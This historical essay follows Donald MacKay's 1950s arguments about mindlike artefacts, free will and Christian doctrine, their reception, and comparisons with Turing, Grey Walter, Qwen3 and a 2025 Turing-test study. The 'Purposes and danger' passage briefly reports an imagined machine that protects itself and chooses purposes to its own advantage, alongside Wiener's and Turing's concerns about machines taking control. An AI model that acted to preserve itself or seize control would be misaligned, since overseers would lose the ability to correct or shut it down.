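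Believing the prediction changes the part of the man's brain that takes it in, so a description of that part that was accurate beforehand goes out of date. If the scientist instead describes the state that belief would produce, the description is accurate only if the man believes it. As Norman summarises the argument, there is therefore no prediction that the man would be both right to believe and wrong to disbelieve. MacKay called the choice "logically indeterminate" for the man. The man can rightly believe that he has a decision to make, and that it will not be made unless he makes it.

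Major C. W. Hume proposed a way round this. The scientist might privately predict that the man will choose prunes, tell him that he will choose porridge, and rely on his cussedness to make the real prediction come true. MacKay replied that the scientist could not claim that the man ought to believe what he was told, and that the private prediction would no longer be valid if the scientist told the man about it.

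The argument does seem to show that people cannot treat their own decisions as already settled. MacKay also wanted to deny that the scientist's prediction is true, on the ground that a truth is something anyone would be right to believe. This standard is too strict. If Ann's friends are planning a party without her knowledge, "There will be a party and Ann does not know" is true, although Ann cannot come to believe it without making it false. A determinist can likewise say that a prediction in a sealed envelope is true, even if the person it describes would falsify it by believing it.

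### Christian doctrine

MacKay expected his view of the mind to shock some Christians. He thought they were wrong to defend the idea of the mind as a kind of stuff that inhabits the body and pushes it about, because that idea did not seem to him to come from the Bible. He took the main biblical distinction to be between the spirit and the living organism, which includes both mind and body. He regarded spiritual life as a gift from God, not a component that an anatomist could look for. In the 1952 symposium he warned against a "God of the gaps", whom believers find only in what physics has not yet explained, and he thought it equally unwise to place the mind in such gaps.

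MacKay told Harris that a personality could be the same in copper or protoplasm, just as an algebra problem is the same in ink or chalk, and he saw no conflict between this view and belief in resurrection. He recommended "reverent agnosticism" on whether God restricts the materials from which personalities can be made.

J. T. Aitken thought that an artefact might learn to make moral judgements of a sort, but could never glorify God unless God gave it spirit. MacKay agreed with what he took Aitken to mean, but disliked the suggestion that people possess a spirit in the way they possess a watch. He observed that a man may be both in a towering rage and in pyjamas, but that it is a mistake to ask whether the pyjamas are inside the rage.

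Cundy's most serious objection, following C. S. Lewis, was that if mechanical causes fully explain our thoughts, we have no grounds for trusting any of them, including the thought that they have mechanical causes. MacKay answered with the example of a calculating machine. Electrical causes explain why a particular answer appears, but we need mathematics to show that the answer follows. He said that asking whether reason is mechanical is as senseless as asking whether algebra is chalky.

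MacKay's example shows that an answer can have a physical cause and also be correct. But the wrong answers from a machine with a faulty valve have electrical causes too. We trust a working calculator because its designers made the electrical events follow the arithmetic. Cundy was entitled to ask what makes the physical events in a brain follow sound reasoning. MacKay could have pointed to his own artefact, in which feedback strengthens the responses that succeed.

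### Brains, computers and persons

MacKay later became stricter about language. In a 1962 paper that Norman discusses, he wrote that it is nonsense to say "machines can think", because even in humans it is the person who thinks, not the mass of nerve cells. For him, the sensible question was whether anyone could build an artefact that called for personal language. It would have to behave in the ways we associate with thinking and feeling, and we would have to be willing to enter into dialogue with it. If it did behave that way and we still held back, he thought our trouble would be "not a failure of evidence, but a failure of nerve".

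MacKay summarised his work again in *Brain and Mind*, a 1965 collection edited by J. R. Smythies, in which the psychologist John Beloff was one of the commentators. A reviewer who signed as E. A. R. thought their exchange produced "the most sparks" in the book and that Beloff's criticisms ranged "from the cautious to the devastating". In a later paper on artificial intelligence, Beloff argued that the mind-brain problem is primarily about what minds are, and only secondarily about how they function. MacKay had always accepted that behaviour cannot prove the presence of a mind, but his remark about nerve is harder to reconcile with Beloff's point, since a person who holds back may simply think the more important question is still unanswered.

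MacKay (1985), in *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, gave a good reason for holding back in some cases. He imagined a secret agent called Bloggs, who has a family and hates classical music, posing as a music-loving bachelor called Joe. Bloggs can answer unexpected questions in character, so people can meet Joe and form an opinion of him, but there is still only one person there. MacKay argued that a program that acts a part entirely by rule gives us no more reason than Joe does to believe in an extra person, however satisfying the conversation. This is similar to Mays's point in 1952 that it matters how a machine gets its results. The comparison is imperfect, because we know that Bloggs has a mind with which to play Joe, and we are trying to find out whether the machine has one.

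MacKay thought that machines need not work entirely by rule. A slide rule gives its answer through a physical experiment, and he believed that brain cells, whose chances of firing constantly vary, work more like slide rules than like digital switches. He held that no finite set of rules is completely equivalent to such an experiment. But a digital computer can imitate a slide rule to any desired accuracy, so it is not obvious why the difference should matter to consciousness.

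MacKay also suggested that a conscious system might need a level that supervises the rest, sets its goals and evaluates itself. He cited clinical evidence that fairly small injuries deep in the brain can abolish consciousness, while surgeons can remove large areas of the cortex without doing so.

MacKay did not claim that a random, experimenting mechanism with such a level would be conscious. If people ever made a conscious being artificially, he thought they would be procreating, which God permits, and not creating in the theologian's sense. He still maintained that people think and that neither brains nor computers do. He considered it "a genuinely open question" whether an artificial system could be the brain of a conscious person.

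## The paper's place in research on machine intelligence

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* appeared in the journal *Mind* in October 1950, the month before MacKay read his own paper. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. MacKay's claim was more general because it covered any behavioural test that anyone could specify, including Turing's game.

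Turing also considered adding a random element to a digital computer. He said that people sometimes describe such a machine as having free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself". He pointed out that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because choices that depend on the digits of π look much the same. This raises a difficulty for MacKay, as Pitts's objection to Ashby's random settings did. The digits of π would give an artefact enough variety for originality, but anyone who knew the rule could predict its choices, and MacKay needed real unpredictability for his analogue of free will.

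MacKay did not get the idea of controlled randomness from Turing's paper. In the 1952 lecture, he cited that paper together with his own article from the September 1949 issue of *The Christian Graduate*.

Turing and MacKay were closer on learning. Turing proposed building a "child machine" and educating it with rewards and punishments, so that whatever it did just before a reward became more likely to happen again. MacKay's feedback changes the probabilities of responses in much the same way. But Turing expected to do this by programming an ordinary digital computer, and in December 1950 he gave the Ratio Club a talk called "Educating a Digital Computer". MacKay wanted different hardware, with elements that respond by chance.

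### Machines that worked

Ashby's Homeostat was running well before either paper appeared. The University of Illinois Archives date its successful testing to March 1948 and describe it as the first mechanical demonstration of "ultrastability", Ashby's term for a system's ability to regain stability by changing its own settings. Ashby showed the machine at the Macy conference in early 1952. It had no counterpart to MacKay's symbols, because none of its parts represented anything outside the machine. It also searched blindly, while MacKay's artefact was supposed to use partial success as a guide.

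The physiologist William Grey Walter, another member of the Ratio Club, built small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. Boden, in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, says Walter built them from war-surplus parts and old alarm clocks. Each had two valves, two relays and two motors, one for driving and one for steering. In the dark, the drive motor ran at half speed and the steering motor at full speed, so the tortoise wandered about. In moderate light, the steering motor switched off and the tortoise headed for the lamp at full speed. In strong light, the steering motor came on again at half speed and the tortoise turned away. If its shell hit something, it backed off.

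Walter hoped to model "free-will in the sense of unpredictability", and he thought a tortoise showed something like it when it chose between two equally bright lights. The tortoise went to whichever light its rotating photocell detected first. By MacKay's test this is not indeterminacy, because two identical tortoises that started in the same position with their photocells pointing the same way would go to the same light.

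The tortoises also illustrate MacKay's distinction between receiving a signal and recognising something. At a meeting of the British Association, one of them kept moving towards women's legs, presumably because their nylon stockings reflected the light. It responded to brightness and could not tell a stocking from a lamp.

Walter's learning circuit, CORA, came nearer to MacKay's mechanism. If a whistle repeatedly sounded just before a flash of light, a tortoise connected to CORA would learn to approach when it heard the whistle alone. Walter argued that responding to part of an association as if the whole were present was essentially pattern recognition. MacKay also required an internal response with the form of the thing recognised, which CORA did not make.

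According to Boden, scientists commonly dismissed Walter's tortoises as toys for nearly thirty years. Newspaper publicity put some scientists off, and Walter never published an extended account of what the machines meant for theory. MacKay, by contrast, had worked out the theory at length but had no machine to show.

### Purposes and danger

Wiener worried about what purposive machines might do. In *Cybernetics* he warned that automation could devalue the ordinary human brain much as earlier machinery had devalued the human arm. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. A machine that pursues a goal literally could be dangerous in the same way. In 1960 he wrote that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that the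 purpose we put into it is the one we really want. Turing said in a 1951 talk that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

MacKay gave no such warning in his abstract of the 1951 paper or in the 1952 lecture. He used self-guided missiles only to illustrate feedback. He listed the ability to "form and change its own purposes" among an artefact's abilities, and seems to have regarded it as a strength. He was concerned instead that both Christians and their opponents might misunderstand what the artefact implied about human beings.

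J. T. Aitken came closest to the subject in the discussion of the lecture, when he remarked that a machine that learned from experience was unlikely to "commit suicide" and would choose whatever was most advantageous to itself. MacKay answered Aitken's remarks about spirit but did not respond to this one. An artefact that chose its own purposes and protected itself would give considerable support to Wiener's worry. MacKay may not have thought such an artefact harmless, but he believed that building anything comparable to a human brain was impracticable, which made the question less pressing.

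### The Teddington symposium

In November 1958 the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, near London, held a symposium called "The Mechanisation of Thought Processes". In his paper there, "Operational Aspects of Intellect", MacKay argued for machines that combined analogue and digital methods, as he had in his 1949 memorandum.

McCulloch wanted to see the memorandum in print. Mendon-Plasek (2023) reports in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* that MacKay gave it to McCulloch at the Ratio Club's first meeting and that McCulloch then circulated it in the United States. In 1958 McCulloch called it one of his "old treasured possessions". The proceedings included it as an appendix to MacKay's paper.

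Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, objected that an analogue can itself be digital. A street map is an analogue of a town because it shares the town's layout, and a computer can store the map as a list of numbers and still use it to find a route. So even if a machine needs an internal model of its surroundings, as MacKay thought, the model need not consist of smoothly varying voltages. MacKay never gave up the distinction between analogue and digital, and his 1985 argument about slide rules still depended on it.

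Minsky's other objection was that a good search need not be random. In an example from Turing's 1950 paper, a machine has to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81. A machine that counts upwards from 51 finds it on the 31st try, while one that draws numbers at random, without recording which ones it has tried, takes 149 tries on average. Counting upwards would have done badly if the answer had been 199, so chance does protect a machine against an unlucky order. But a good clue about where to look also protects it, and usually saves much more time.

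The symposium also discussed the exponential growth in the number of possible sequences, which would have made blind trial hopeless for the 1951 artefact. Random choice does not reduce that number. The artefact relied on feedback to reduce it, so, as Minsky's objection would suggest, most of the benefit comes from feedback rather than chance.

### Readers and descendants

Mendon-Plasek treats MacKay as one of three early cases of what researchers were calling machine learning by 1953. The others are Anthony Oettinger's 1952 learning program and a computing textbook by Andrew and Kathleen Booth. Mendon-Plasek thinks these researchers valued learning because it might help a machine act sensibly on incomplete or contradictory information. MacKay fits this description well, since in the 1951 paper he objected to the assumption that all data are exact and lead to unique conclusions. He pointed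 out that in ordinary human dealings we can usually only estimate how probable several conclusions are.

MacKay contrasted his account of recognition with template matching, which he attributed to McCulloch and Wiener. He compared his artefact to a blindfolded person who identifies a triangle by running a finger round its outline. He thought responses at one level could become the vocabulary of the level above. In Mendon-Plasek's illustration, the steps that identify letters on a page are then used to work out the grammar of a sentence. Later pattern-recognition programs also built complicated features from simple ones, but this resemblance does not show whether their programmers had read MacKay.

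The Ratio Club's membership is a poor guide to the paper's readership. Williams (2024) argues in *A serendipity of mavericks*, an Oxford thesis on the Ratio Club, that the club was neither the whole of British cybernetics nor its most significant part. MacKay probably reached many people in person. He had a Rockefeller scholarship for 1951, and Mendon-Plasek says he spent half the year visiting more than 120 American laboratories and the other half with McCulloch.

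MacKay developed the ideas further in two 1956 papers, "Towards an Information-Flow Model of Human Behaviour" in the *British Journal of Psychology* and "The Epistemological Problem for Automata" in *Automata Studies*, a collection edited by Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy. In 1963, Sayre and Crosson reprinted the 1951 paper in *The Modeling of Mind*. They wanted to encourage communication between philosophers of mind and the people who were simulating mental behaviour on computers, and hoped the book would be useful in the classroom.

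The American philosopher Daniel Dennett was one of the book's readers. He listed the anthology, but not MacKay's 1951 paper, in the bibliography of his Oxford thesis, *The Mind and the Brain* (May 1965). The thesis quotes MacKay's "information-flow" paper, which defines storage as any change of state that results from received information and can influence later activity. This definition suited Dennett because it applied equally to brains and computers. He later recalled, in a passage quoted on The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* page, that the mid-1960s had been lonely and that most of his encouragement had come from "a few visionaries in science and engineering", among whom he named MacKay second, after McCulloch.

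Dennett's philosophical conclusions were very different from MacKay's. In the thesis, he wrote that one is either a physicalist or an animist, with no middle ground, whereas MacKay's complementary descriptions were an attempt to find one. Dennett also considered the large literature on whether machines can think "quite futile", although he agreed that a machine could do anything a mind can do.

MacKay's influence on theories of perception is better documented. Many of these theories now hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and revises its picture of the world when the predictions fail. In *Whatever Next?* (2013), the philosopher Andy Clark traces the idea to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz and names MacKay's 1956 paper on automata among the influential works that took it up.

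A simple version works as follows. Let r be the brain's current estimate of some cause, such as the brightness of a lamp, and let x be the signal that arrives. If the brain expects a signal of 2r, its error is

e = x − 2r

In a predictive model, the brain adjusts its estimate until the error between the predicted and actual signals disappears. MacKay's artefact likewise adjusts an internal response until its evaluator registers no mismatch. But that response replicates the object through a sequence of acts, like tracing an outline, while a predictive model only needs to anticipate the signal, so it can also handle colours and smells, which have no outline to trace.

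The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik had proposed similar ideas in Britain before MacKay. In 1943, two years before his death, Craik argued that thought uses small-scale models of reality to predict events. Husbands and Holland write that many members of the Ratio Club admired Craik, but they name Bates, Walter and two psychologists, not MacKay, as the members he especially influenced.

### The word-printing machine

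In the 1952 lecture, MacKay took the opposite approach, starting with a machine that behaved at random and asking how to give it some order. His example was a typewriter with a key for each of 5,000 words. At first it punches keys at random and prints a jumble. The designer then makes some keys more likely to be punched than others, and these probabilities change with the words already printed, according to stored information about what could sensibly follow them.

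Shannon had produced similar text by hand in 1948. He opened a book at random, picked a word, looked for the next place it occurred, and copied down the word that followed. He then looked for that word elsewhere, and so on.

A machine needs a lot of stored information to do this well. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, a table with a weight for every word after every possible pair of words would have 125 billion entries. MacKay called the labour of supplying the information "prodigious" and suggested that the machine could acquire it through a kind of natural selection. Someone might sit beside it, as one would with a child, and signal whether its latest words made sense. These signals would make successful sequences more likely and eliminate the failures. He added that the machine could in principle "extract its own corrective signals" if it had enough ordinary English text in a suitable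 code. Information from the outside world would then make its output relevant as well as meaningful.

Present-day language models also generate text by repeatedly selecting from a weighted vocabulary. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang et al., 2025) describes one such family, Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Step | MacKay's machine (1952) | Qwen3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 5,000 words | 151,669 tokens (words or parts of words) |
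| Starting point | random key-punching | a neural network with random settings |
| Source of the weights | stored information about word sequences | a calculation by the network from the preceding text |
| Learning from text | proposed in one sentence | 36 trillion tokens |
| Learning from a teacher | signals of success or failure | rewards from automatic checks and from models of human preferences |
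| Relevance | signals from the outside world | mainly the user's message |

In the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next in a piece of text. Its error, or loss, is

loss = −ln p

Suppose the text reads "eaten my lunch" and the model gives "lunch" a probability of 20%. The loss is 1.61. The training procedure then slightly changes the numbers in the network to reduce the loss. If the probability rises to 25%, the loss falls to 1.39.

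The text supplies the right answer every time, while MacKay's teacher can only mark what the machine prints. If 100 of the 5,000 words make sense after "eaten my", a machine that punches keys at random will receive an encouraging signal on only 2% of its attempts. Teaching by reward works much better once a model can already write. Qwen3's developers used it at that stage, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical and programming problems.

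The larger difference between the two systems is that a language model stores what it has learned in a single network, which it uses for every prediction, rather than in a table of sequences. What it learns from one sentence therefore affects how it continues many others, including sentences that nobody has written before. MacKay did not explain in his lecture how the typewriter would handle a sequence that was new to it. His account of abstraction in the 1951 paper addresses a similar problem for shapes, but he did not apply it to the typewriter.

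Chance still plays a part when a trained model generates text. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the most probable token. A very low temperature makes the output repetitive, and a very high one turns it into a jumble like the one MacKay's machine began with. According to Mendon-Plasek, MacKay had associated too little noise with a lack of imagination and too much with "distorted and hallucinatory impressions" in the 1949 memorandum.

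These similarities do not make MacKay's machine an ancestor of the language model. The statistical study of text goes back at least to 1913, when the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov published counts of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Shannon and later speech recognition researchers continued this work. There is no known evidence that the people who built language models drew on MacKay's lecture to the Victoria Institute.

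### Turing's test in 2025

Language models have allowed researchers to check MacKay's claim about tests against the test Turing specified. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online research platform. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The researchers told some of the models to play a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

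| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing the character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played the character, interrogators picked it as the human significantly more often than the 50% expected from random guessing, and so more often than they picked the actual human. Turing's prediction required only that interrogators be right no more than 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 met this threshold even without the character, when interrogators were right in 64% of games, but ELIZA and GPT-4o did not.

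The result supports MacKay's view that it was a mistake to defend human dignity by looking for a conversational test that no artefact could pass, but it does not settle whether there is anyone there to talk to. GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a character, which makes it rather like Bloggs posing as Joe. MacKay thought that a convincing performance of this kind gave no reason to believe in an extra person.

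The experiment gives less support to MacKay's stronger principle, that to specify a test exactly is to specify a mechanism that can meet it. Turing specified the test in 1950, but his description did not show how to build GPT-4.5. Its developers had to train a network on an enormous amount of text, and they could not have written down the resulting mechanism in advance.
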